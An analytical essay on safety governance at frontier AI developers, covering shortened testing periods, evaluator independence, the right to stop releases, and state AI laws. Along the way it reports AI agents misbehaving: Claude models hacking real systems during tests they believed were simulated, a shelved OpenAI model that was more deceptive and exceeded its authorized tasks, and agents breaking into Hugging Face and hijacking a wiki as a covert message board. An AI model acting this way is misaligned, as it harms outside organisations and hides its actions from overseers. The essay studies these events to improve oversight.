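OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023, which left about seven months for testing and changes. The Washington Post reported that OpenAI compressed the safety tests for GPT-4o into one week in May 2024 to meet a launch date its leaders had already set. The company said it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its staff. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that some testers had less than a week to test o3, which had not yet been released. One person who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that some of its dangerous capabilities were discovered only after two months.

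These reports fit Rasmussen's prediction, but they are weak evidence of a trend. They come mostly from unnamed people, who may have been unhappy with the company, and they measure different things. The seven-month figure covers the whole period between training and release, whereas the one-week figure is the time particular testers had. OpenAI said that automated tests had made its evaluations faster, and for later models, staff could reuse tests they had to invent for GPT-4.

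On 18 November 2026, Google released Gemini 4 Neon, its fourth model in seven weeks, according to the independent testing company Artificial Analysis. Google can test several models at once, so the pace of releases doesn't show how long it tested each one, but a faster pace does require more testers.

Suppose a company has 40 testers and tests every model for eight weeks. If it releases a model every eight weeks, all 40 can work on each one, which gives it 320 weeks of testers' time. If it releases one every two weeks, four models are in testing at any moment, and each gets 80 weeks of testers' time. Every model still spends eight weeks in testing, so a manager who looks only at the calendar will see no change. Google may have hired more testers or automated more of the work, and closely related models can share some tests. Its release dates are a reason to ask whether each model got less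 of the testers' time, but answering that would require its staffing figures.

### The tests that reached the internet

Between 30 July and 9 September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into other organizations' computer systems during tests of their hacking skills. The models' instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but the test environments were online. Alspach (2026) reports in *5 Things To Know On Anthropic Claude Autonomous Hack* that one model reached a production database, another published a malicious software package that 15 real systems downloaded, and a third scanned about 9,000 targets.

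Anthropic blamed the incidents partly on its models' motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. But Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also calls the incidents "a failure of operational security", and its account suggests several organizational causes.

One cause was an unclear division of responsibility. An outside company, Irregular, built the test environments, and a misunderstanding between it and Anthropic left the internet connection open, according to Xinhua's *Anthropic discloses real-world cyber evaluation incidents involving AI models* (2026). All four incidents involved Irregular. At Glenbrook, too, a controller and a signaller each relied on an incomplete picture of what the other knew. Trying to reach an outside website from inside each environment before the tests began would probably have exposed the mistake.

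The missing check mattered more because Anthropic had deliberately removed the models' usual safeguards against hacking to measure what the models could do. This is normal for such tests, but it left the network's isolation as the main protection for outsiders.

Anthropic was also slow to notice the incidents. The earliest happened in January 2026, but the company did not begin reviewing its records until 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar problem with its own models. The review missed the January incident, and staff found the records of it in August while preparing material for METR. At Texas City, the refinery's computers had likewise kept records of years of dangerous startups, but managers never looked at them.

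None of this establishes that Anthropic was rushing to release a model. The only haste its account describes came later, in the search for incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company relied on an AI agent for the first search of about 141,000 records, partly because it wanted to disclose the incidents quickly, and that this search missed some records. Anthropic later scanned about 481 million records and found no other case as serious. Interviews with the people who set up the tests would be better evidence of schedule pressure than the company's own account. NASA's senior managers denied that there had been schedule pressure before the loss of Columbia, but their staff disagreed.

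### Anthropic's delay

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and usually longest stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. Anthropic wanted the time mainly to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) from theft and to improve its alignment. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that the company would extend it if necessary. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that Anthropic had also paused the general release of new advanced models.

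Anthropic will also try a 14-day waiting period after it trains a model that advances the frontier, during which it will not use that model for research on making later models more capable. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, estimates that the six-week delay pushes back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though it thinks its model slightly underestimates the effect (Lifland 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). The effect is small because Anthropic's researchers can keep improving their methods during the delay and use them when pretraining starts.

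The 14-day wait would have a larger effect if Anthropic applied it to every new model while AI takes over AI research. It would then delay full automation of that research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) used the same group's forecasting model and found that a 14-day wait would postpone superintelligence by 37 days. These delays are modest because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

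In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) scathingly compares the offer to slowing a car from 90 to 85 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. But the AI Futures estimate is of how long the measures postpone danger, and Anthropic gave a different reason for delaying pretraining. If Anthropic uses the six weeks to secure the weights before there is anything new to steal, the delay could be worthwhile even if it postpones dangerous capabilities by only three days. It is hard for outsiders to tell whether Anthropic does this. Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had simply finished one round of pretraining and would have spent the time on later stages of training anyway.

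Investors did not seem to mind the delay. Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading on the day of the announcement, according to a Reuters story that Parekh (2026) relays in *AI*. One morning's trading is weak evidence because prices move for many reasons, but it does not suggest that the delay had brought the company close to its economic boundary.

Amodei also thinks competition can push toward safety. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had persuaded them. He says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. This is a plausible counter-pressure, similar to that from government customers, who seem to keep injury rates down at their suppliers. It should work better for practices that job applicants can see, such as a published policy,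 than for those they can't, such as the number of days a company spent testing its last model.

In November 2026, OpenAI also said in *Managing frontier AI risk* that its stricter requirements were slowing its releases, and it had shelved a model that autumn. Both companies set their own requirements, so either could relax them if a rival pulled ahead.

### What would show drift

The published facts are not enough to tell whether safety margins at these companies are shrinking. The history of OpenAI's computing promise and the reports of shorter tests suggest a gradual decline up to 2025. The announcements of late 2026 suggest the opposite, and Google's pace is consistent with either. Anthropic's faulty test environments reveal a gap in a defense, but it is unclear whether the gap was growing or had been there from the start.

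A developer could answer the question with records it probably already has, if it kept them in the same form for every release.

| Record for each release | Sign of drift | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Days between testers getting the final version and its release | Fewer days | Staff may have tested earlier versions for longer |
| Hours of testers' time | Fewer hours | Software may have taken over some tests |
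| Exceptions granted to the company's own safety rules | More exceptions | The company may loosen a rule so that nobody needs an exception |
| Serious findings still open at release | More findings | Testers may be getting better at finding problems |

The records are most useful together. Automation may explain a fall in testing time if open findings and exceptions stay low, but that explanation is much less likely if open findings rise. The company would also have to publish changes to its rules and to its definition of "serious", since either could make a worsening record look better.

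Drift would still take a while to detect. Suppose tests start at 30 days on average and get 2 days shorter with each release, but individual tests vary around that trend with a standard deviation of 10 days. It would take 11 releases before the downward trend is likely to reach twice its standard error, and by then the average test would last only 10 days. A company that releases a model every three months would need two and a half years to collect this evidence, while one that kept up Google's autumn pace would need about four and a half months.

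Computing power is easier to verify than effort. Anthropic calls it "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research (Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*). *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that companies log every job their chips run and publish how much computing power goes to each use. Dean and Larsen think strict audits could limit the error to about 6 percent even if a company tried to cheat. If that means 6 percentage points, audits could confirm that capabilities work had fallen from 66 to 20 percent of the total, as in their example, but could not detect a cut in a safety budget that is itself about 6 percent of research computing.

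In November 2026 OpenAI published the trend in its models' pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and Anthropic followed in December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, notes that labs rarely share such data. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that each company set limits based partly on loss and cross each one only after reaching a milestone in understanding and monitoring its models. This resembles Rasmussen's remedy of making the boundary visible. But pretraining loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems, so a model could become more dangerous with no change in its loss.

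## Who can delay or stop an AI model

Pachocki's milestones would hold a model back only if someone at the company could enforce them against colleagues who wanted to go ahead. BP, Boeing and NASA all employed people to raise objections, and what happened to those people suggests four questions to ask about anyone in that job. Does someone other than the colleagues pushing to go ahead decide their pay and careers? Do they have their own budget? Can they stop a release, or only advise against it? If they are overruled, can they take their objection to the board or the public?

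### OpenAI

Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group of company leaders recommends which safeguards a dangerous model needs. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, appoints the group's members and can approve or reject its recommendations. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion document for Californian and European regulators, covers risks such as a single incident that kills more than 50 people or does $1 billion of damage. If the remaining risk is above an acceptable level, OpenAI will not deploy the model without further safeguards. But deciding whether a model has reached a danger threshold takes a "holistic judgment", which gives whoever makes it a lot of discretion. OpenAI publishes material changes to the framework within 30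 days, so a looser rule could be in force for a month before outsiders hear of it.

The committee has become more independent since OpenAI created it in May 2024 with Sam Altman as a member. Altman left it that September, and Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair. OpenAI said at the time that the committee could delay a release "along with the full board". If that meant the full board had to agree, directors who favored a launch could have outvoted the committee. OpenAI (2025) described the power to delay a release as the committee's own. Under OpenAI's October 2025 agreement with California's attorney general, the committee can also halt a release that the company's risk thresholds would allow.

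The committee has a real right to stop a model, but it relies on company leaders to brief it on the safety tests for each major model. A director who sees only a summary is in much the same position as the senior NASA reviewers who got ten minutes on an issue that engineers had argued about for a day.

### Anthropic

Anthropic puts one executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, in charge of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it handles dangerous models. Under the October 2024 version, the officer and the chief executive together decided whether a model was safe enough to release. They had to show the decision and the evidence to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust before going ahead.

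Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the company's chief science officer, took the post that month. A co-founder is hard to fire, which helps when the officer has to refuse a colleague. But a co-founder has a large stake in the company, and a chief science officer wants the research to succeed. The risk is similar to the one at NASA, where an official had to assess his own work.

Anthropic last updated its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in May 2026. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research center GovAI, explains that version 3.0 introduced reports that assess both overall risk and marginal risk, which is the risk Anthropic adds to what other developers already create. If the case for going ahead rests partly on marginal risk, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve.

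That approval matters because the marginal argument is easy to make in a race. If three companies each have a model that could help build the same weapon, each can truthfully say that its release changes little, and all three release their models. Trustees with no shares in Anthropic are better placed than its executives to resist this argument. However, the policy does not require them to resist it, and Anthropic can still proceed after declaring the industry's overall risk unacceptably high.

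The trust can now also check what management tells it. Since April, it has been able to request an outside review of a risk report and approve the reviewer, according to Signal and Syntax's *Anthropic updates its Responsible Scaling Policy to expand external review* (2026).

### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 sets alert thresholds to warn early that a model may be close to a dangerous capability. When a model reaches one, the company writes a response plan and submits it to internal bodies "such as" its AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council "and/or" a compliance council at Google. This wording does not specify which council has to agree or what happens if two of them disagree.

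Executives ran both of DeepMind's own councils in 2025. Shane Legg, a co-founder, led the AGI Safety Council, and the chief operating officer co-chaired the other. Alphabet's board is above them, and Larry Page and Sergey Brin can replace its directors. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), the 2026 framework provides for external evaluations "as appropriate", so the company decides when they happen.

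### Three lines of defense

*Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) proposes that AI companies adopt the standard way banks divide these jobs. The first line is the managers who build and sell the product and are responsible for its risks. The second is specialist risk staff, who help and challenge those managers. The third is internal audit, which checks the work of both and reports to the board.

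At an AI developer, a research lead might choose the tests for a new model. Risk staff would ask what those tests could miss, and auditors would later check that the tests had run as described. For the hacking tests that reached the internet, an auditor might have asked Anthropic for proof that the outside company's test environments were offline.

The model spread after the financial crisis of 2007–2008. In a 2015 survey of more than 14,000 internal auditors, 75 percent said their organization used it, though the survey left out those who had never heard of it. Schuett found no good study of whether the model reduces risk. The closest was a survey of 37 heads of audit at multinational companies in Germany, which found that managers of audited units perceived a greater fall in risk than managers of units that had not been audited.

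Critics of the model say that risk staff at banks are often too close to the people making the profits, know less about the business, and may see only what those people choose to show them. Each line may also relax because the others exist, as could happen with the ferry whose departments each relied on the others' checks. Schuett accepts these points but thinks they are reasons to implement the model well. That is reasonable, but it also means that adopting the model on paper proves very little.

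In 2022 Schuett found no sign that any big technology company or AI laboratory had adopted the three lines of defense model, although the big companies did have internal auditors. The safety chapter of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, asks for a similar structure. Developers that sign it, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, agree to assign responsibility for owning risks, for supporting and monitoring the risk owners, for independent assurance, and for board oversight.

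OpenAI's framework for complying with the code makes the board of its Irish subsidiary responsible for oversight in Europe but assigns no role to internal audit. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group does second-line work, though its members are company leaders and the chief executive can reject their advice. Anthropic has a team that does second-line work by stress-testing the company's safety arguments. The third line, internal audit, is the hardest to find at either company.

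### The model OpenAI shelved

In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, who leads safety at the company, said the model fell short of its standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Reuters, citing a Wall Street Journal report, said the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorized tasks.

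The tests gave a bad result, it reached people who could act on it, and they gave up a planned launch. This counts against the cynical view that AI companies run safety tests for show.

The episode doesn't show that anyone could have stopped the model against the chief executive's wishes. Outsiders can't tell whether the Safety and Security Committee overruled Altman or Altman read the results and agreed at once. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to stop the model, since few customers want an agent that deceives them and exceeds its instructions. The company gave up fairly little, because it released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

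Stopping an unsafe model is stronger evidence of an independent check when management badly wanted to release the model. As a rough calculation, suppose a company with a strong independent check would stop 80 percent of its unsafe models, while a company without one would stop only the 40 percent that would also be bad for business. If we start out thinking that OpenAI is equally likely to be either, seeing it stop one unsafe model raises the probability that it has a strong check from 50 to 67 percent. Now suppose the unsafe model is one that management badly wants to release, such as a reliable, popular model that also helps people make weapons. If a company with a strong check would still stop 80 percent of such models, but a company without one would stop only 5 percent, seeing OpenAI stop one raises the probability from 50 to 94 percent.

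We would also need to know how many models with similar results OpenAI had released. In November 2025, Kolter declined to tell the Associated Press whether the committee had ever halted a release or required changes to one, citing confidentiality.

### The October dismissals

On 9 October 2026, less than two weeks after news of the shelved model, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". OpenAI said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

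The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, the outside evaluator, and replied that talking to METR was the job. According to the Associated Press, the three also wrote in a letter that they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

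Both accounts could be partly true. A researcher can break a confidentiality rule by telling an evaluator something accurate and important, and a company can enforce the rule sincerely while also protecting itself from criticism. To judge between the accounts, an outsider would need to see the rule and the messages, and to know whether OpenAI had fired product staff for similar breaches.

The effect on colleagues depends less on who is right. Researchers who work with METR now know that a misjudged message could get them fired, so reporting a concern has become riskier, even if the written policy is the same as before. Managers of aviation reporting programs feared that a single punishment would have this effect. The episode also settles the first of the four questions for safety researchers on the payroll, because the company whose models they assess can dismiss them.

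### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside evaluators work for separate employers, and in 2026 developers began to let some of them work inside their companies. In principle, these embedded evaluators have nearly the same access as employees. In the first trial, in March, one METR staff member spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities.

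That summer, METR and Redwood Research, another safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI after its models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Charnock and colleagues report that the investigators could not query the model involved and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

In September the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI promised outside evaluators employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave a six-person METR team company equipment, workspace and internal tools in October. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organizations. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* give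 detailed terms for two of these agreements.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | Ongoing | Four months | Six weeks |
| Access | Employee-like | Selected models, training records and approved staff | A handful of models, selected tests and their records |
| What the company can redact | Sensitive non-public information | Confidential information, but not a finding merely because it is unfavorable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
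| Limits on publication | No company veto | Evidence from staff conversations needs OpenAI's confirmation or independent proof | Nothing on models used only inside OpenAI |

The other two are METR and Goodfire. METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and can set its own priorities within it. Goodfire studies the inner workings of models, and its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He welcomes the program but says it falls short of Altman's promise, and Transluce says its access is not "employee-like".

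The biggest difference is in access to staff. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, says that only two of the four organizations seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal messages. If an employee OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive. A month after the dismissals, an employee with a complaint about a manager is unlikely to accept that condition. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to other staff and can ask the company to confirm things they learn informally.

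Anthropic has already used its redaction rights to remove most of the key evidence from METR's November report. METR could still state its main conclusions about risk and disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing, but they have to take the conclusions on trust. Apollo and Transluce can also say publicly how redactions affected their conclusions, which gives OpenAI some reason to redact sparingly.

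Transluce's restriction on internal models is more serious. Developers use their newest models internally before selling them, and a model that a company shelves may stay internal permanently. If Transluce had tested GPT-6.1 Astra on these terms, it could not have published its findings.

A right to delay publication can also make a warning come too late. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in September OpenAI asked assessors to allow time for problems to be fixed before publishing. This makes sense for a security flaw that attackers could exploit. But if an assessor finds dangerous behavior ten days before a launch and has to wait 30 days to publish, the public learns of it 20 days after the model comes out. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic has no veto over METR's conclusions, and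 METR published its assessment of October's research by 5 November, so any delay there was short.

None of these evaluators can stop a model. Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, but a bank cannot remove its supervisors. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has. It adds that METR fails the independence standard for financial auditors, because some of its staff have close social ties to people at AI companies and it shares a research center with some of them. METR itself disclosed these facts. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) rules out evaluators who hold its equity, but that rule does not address friendships or the fear of losing access.

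Gyges is right about authority, but an evaluator can be useful without it. The vulnerabilities found in March were real, and Anthropic had missed them. *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) raises the bigger worry that evaluators' findings may have little influence on companies' decisions.

### Independence and the right to stop

| | Separate pay and career | Separate budget | Right to stop a release | Route to the board or public |
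|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | No | None disclosed | No, it recommends | The board committee oversees decisions on its advice |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Yes, its members are directors | None disclosed | Yes | It belongs to the board |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer | No | None disclosed | Shared with the chief executive in the 2024 policy | Reports to the board and trust |
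| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Yes | None disclosed | Only when the case rests partly on marginal risk | Elects most directors |
| Google DeepMind's councils | No, executives lead them | None disclosed | They approve response plans | Through executives |
| METR at Anthropic | Yes | Yes, though Anthropic supplies equipment | No | Public reports, with redactions |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Yes | Yes, though OpenAI pays for computing | No | The board committee and public reports |

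The people who know the most about a model mostly lack the power to stop it, while OpenAI's committee and Anthropic's trust have some power but depend on others for information. Transluce's agreement with OpenAI does the most to connect people who know about a model with people who can stop it. OpenAI's committee will receive Transluce's findings without redactions, and Transluce can take a concern directly to the committee if talks with executives fail. Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI, but OpenAI approves which Transluce staff may take part and decides whether to grant requests for more access.

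Charnock and colleagues propose making that kind of route standard, with continuous access for evaluators, detailed public reports at least every quarter and a published response from the company. They also propose that evaluators take the most serious unresolved problems to a government body once other checks have failed. A six-week pilot can't replace this, because OpenAI can schedule the next difficult release after the evaluators have left.

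## Comparing structural changes at frontier AI developers

Outside evaluation depends on the companies' goodwill unless somebody makes it compulsory, since Anthropic could revoke METR's access and OpenAI can let its pilot programs lapse. Other structural changes meant to improve safety have similar weaknesses. Even a change that addresses a real cause of accidents can fail because nobody can impose it, or because the company evades it or drops it when money is short.

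The table compares eight levers. The ratings are rough, and several could reasonably move up or down a step.

| Lever | Acts on | Evidence from other industries | Ease of evasion | Who can impose it | Time to take effect | Durability under financial strain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deferred or forfeitable pay | Convex payoffs | Fair | Easy | Board or government | Years | Low |
| Liability with compulsory insurance | Limited liability | Good, for insurable harm | Hard | Government | Years | High |
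| Safety head who can stop a release and go to the board | Reporting lines | Weak | Moderate | Board or government | Months | Medium |
| Protected computing and staff budgets | Cost and workload pressure | Fair | Easy | Board or chief executive | Months | Low |
| Minimum test periods | Schedule pressure | Weak | Moderate | Company or government | Next release | Low if voluntary |
| Outside evaluators free to publish | Pressure on leaders | Fair | Moderate | Company or government | Months | Medium |
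| Whistleblower protection | The cost of speaking up | Fair | Moderate | Government | Months to years | High |
| Staged release and slower internal use | Tight coupling | Fair | Moderate | Company or government | Next release | Low if voluntary |

### Evidence from other industries

Compulsory insurance has the best record, because of its effect on small drillers in Texas, but only for harms an insurer can price and pay for.

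The evidence on pay is fair because two large studies link option-heavy pay to more law-breaking, but there is much less evidence that deferring pay or clawing it back reverses this effect. The evidence on budgets is also fair because extra cash reduced injuries in three natural experiments, although nobody measured the effect of setting money aside for safety.

Pilots and airline crews reported far more safety problems once they had less to fear from reporting, which supports whistleblower protection. The evidence for outside evaluators is less direct. Injuries rose at companies that lost stock analysts, but analysts and AI evaluators do very different jobs. Perrow and his engineering critics both favor looser coupling, but its effect on accidents is hard to measure.

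The evidence for giving a head of safety the right to stop work comes mostly from BP, Boeing and NASA, where several things changed at once and there was no comparison group. There is even less evidence for minimum test periods. The loss of the space shuttle Columbia shows that a deadline can distort safety decisions, but not that a minimum test period would have prevented the accident.

### How a company could evade each lever

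Rules on pay and budgets are the easiest to evade. A board can offset a pay penalty by granting more stock options, and a company can meet a safety spending target by relabeling ordinary product tests as safety work.

Insurance is harder to evade because the insurer loses its own money if it overlooks a hazard. A developer might still put risky work into a subsidiary with little cover, or negotiate exclusions for the worst risks.

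The other structural changes are neither the easiest nor the hardest to evade. A chief executive can appoint a compliant safety head, or make sure troubling results arrive too late. A company can keep an eight-week test period but halve the number of testers, or call a new model an update. It can redact an evaluator's findings, or dismiss a whistleblower for an unrelated policy breach. Customers can see whether a release is staged (offered to a few users before everyone else), but not how quickly the company began using the model in its own research.

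### Who can act, and how soon

A willing company could adopt a test period or a staged release for its next model. Hiring safety staff, changing a reporting line or giving outside evaluators access would take months. Changes to pay work more slowly because they mostly affect future awards, and executives keep the shares they already own. Deferring an annual bonus would barely change what Anthropic's founders have at stake. Founders who control the votes can refuse any of these changes.

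Only a government can make every developer buy insurance, and insurers would then need time to work out what to charge. A government can also make whistleblower protections enforceable in court. Such a law can take effect on a fixed date, but employees will probably wait to see what happens to the first few people who rely on it.

Financial strain weakens voluntary safety measures most. A company that needs revenue will be tempted to shorten tests, skip stages and move safety staff to products. Deferred pay also becomes a weak deterrent, because executives give up little by forfeiting nearly worthless shares. A safety head and an outside evaluator can keep working through a crisis, but management will press the safety head harder and may reduce the evaluator's access. Legal protection for whistleblowers doesn't depend on the company's finances. Neither does a duty to insure, as long as regulators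 stop uninsured companies from operating.

### One release decision

Suppose a new model runs large teams of AI agents, and after ten days of tests, a tester reports that the agents sometimes pass messages through outside websites without permission. A fix would take eight weeks and cut the chance of a $500 billion disaster from 1 percent to 0.1 percent. A rival is about to launch, so waiting would cost the company $2 billion in profit. The company is worth $200 billion, and courts would make it pay everything it has if the disaster happened.

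The fix would prevent $4.5 billion of expected harm, so the company ought to wait. But its owners can lose only $200 billion, so the fix saves them just $1.8 billion on average, and they prefer to launch. The table shows what five of the levers would need to do to change the decision, and how much more they would need to do if waiting costs $4 billion.

| Lever | Needed if waiting costs $2 billion | Needed if waiting costs $4 billion |
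|---|---|---|
| Forfeitable pay, for a chief executive who owns 1 percent of the company | More than $222 million at stake | More than $2.4 billion |
| Insurance beyond the company's own assets | More than $22 billion of cover | More than $244 billion |
| An evaluator's report before launch | More than $200 million of lost sales | More than $2.2 billion |
| A two-week limited release | Cuts the chance of disaster by more than 0.25 percentage points | By more than 0.5 points |
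| A 60-day minimum test period | Enough by itself | Enough by itself |

The pay figure is high because the chief executive gains $20 million by launching on time and loses $18 million on average from the extra risk. To cover the $2 million gap, a penalty that applies in 0.9 percent of cases has to exceed $222 million. That is about twelve times what Anthropic paid Dario Amodei for 2025.

Insurance gives the owners a reason to delay launch only if the insurer knows about the fault and charges more for launching with it. OpenAI's reported cover of up to $300 million would add less than $3 million to the owners' financial incentive to wait. The evaluator's report helps only if it appears before launch.

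The minimum test period does best because it removes most of the reward for leaving the fault alone. The company has to wait another 50 days anyway, so the fix delays the launch by only six more. If the $2 billion loss builds up evenly, those six days cost about $214 million, far less than the $1.8 billion the owners save by fixing the fault. But if any change to the model restarted the 60 days, the fix would add 66 days and cost about $2.4 billion, so the owners would wait out the original test period and launch with the fault. A sensible rule would let testers check the repair while engineers finished it.

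A limited release delays the full launch by two weeks instead of eight, but it helps only if the fault would show up among the first few users.

Whether the remaining three levers help depends on who knows about the fault. A safety head with the right to stop the launch could do so at once if they received the tester's report and believed it. Whistleblower protection matters if the tester's manager suppresses the report. A protected budget would come too late to affect this decision, though with more testers the company might have found the fault before committing to a launch date.

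### How the ranking depends on the danger

The executives in this example know the risk and take it anyway. The natural remedies are changes to pay and liability, which change what they stand to gain or lose, and a right to stop, which lets someone else overrule them. Whistleblower protection also helps, because somebody inside the company knows about the risk and could report it.

Suppose instead that years of successful launches have convinced everyone that such faults are harmless, and the chief executive thinks the risk is a tenth of its true size. The forfeitable pay needed to change the chief executive's mind rises from $222 million to more than $20 billion. Liability also becomes a weaker deterrent because the chief executive underestimates the risk. Protected budgets and minimum test periods therefore rank first against gradual drift, since they keep the amount of checking steady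 even when nobody sees much need for it. Outside evaluators rank second because they may be less likely than a long-serving safety head to share the company's idea of what is normal.

Unforeseen interactions are a different kind of problem because nobody knows about the danger beforehand. LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* describes how a swarm of 700 OpenAI agents broke into secure systems at Hugging Face. OpenAI has also admitted that its agents hijacked a German wiki to use as a covert message board. Like the valves at Three Mile Island, 700 agents can interact in too many ways for any test period to cover.

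Staged release and slower internal use rank first here because they limit how far an unforeseen problem can spread. A right to stop becomes useful once someone notices the first sign of trouble, which is more likely if the company has left time to look. Pay and liability rank low because they can't make executives avoid a specific hazard that nobody has imagined, though they may persuade owners to fund more slack in general.

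### What state laws require

Three American states have passed laws on frontier AI. They apply their main duties to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with some duties from 2028 |
| Published safety framework | Yes | Yes | From 1 January 2028 |
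| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Annual independent audit | No | No | From 1 January 2028 |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

A safety framework is a developer's published plan for managing catastrophic risk. California and Illinois define catastrophic risk as the risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) explains that Illinois developers must also publish a summary of their risk assessments by the time they release a new model. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell the authorities within 24 hours.

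Illinois is the first state to require audits, starting in 2028. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that the delay gives people time to build the necessary expertise. The White House wants to move faster, and its AI task force has told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December 2026.

The engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which predates final passage, bars the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other and bars fees that depend on the audit's result. The auditor sees unredacted documents and assesses, among other things, whether the senior staff responsible for safety have enough power. The developer must publish a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. The auditor therefore has better access than most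 of today's evaluators but doesn't control publication. The audit also checks whether the company complied with the law, but a compliant company can still release a dangerous model.

Both California and Illinois can fine a developer for breaking its own framework, which gives voluntary measures some legal force. If a company wrote a 60-day test period into its framework, it could be fined for skipping it. But it could still change the framework, as long as it published the change and a justification within 30 days. The threat of a fine also gives companies a reason to avoid making precise promises.

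The fines are small compared with a large developer's revenue. At its revenue in the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic takes in $1 million about every eight minutes. Like the parents in Haifa who arrived late, a developer might see a modest fine as the price of keeping an incident quiet. A lawsuit by a state attorney general would also bring bad publicity, which probably worries a developer more than the fine. Only attorneys general can enforce the three laws, so injured people can't use them to sue.

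The reporting duty may also miss the warnings most useful for preventing a disaster. In the engrossed Illinois text, a critical safety incident generally involves death, injury or the catastrophic harm described above. The exception is when a model, outside a test designed to provoke this, deceives its developer to escape control in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. The four incidents in which Claude models broke into real companies' systems were near misses that an agency would want to know about, but they would probably not have counted, because nobody was hurt and Anthropic found no attempt at concealment.

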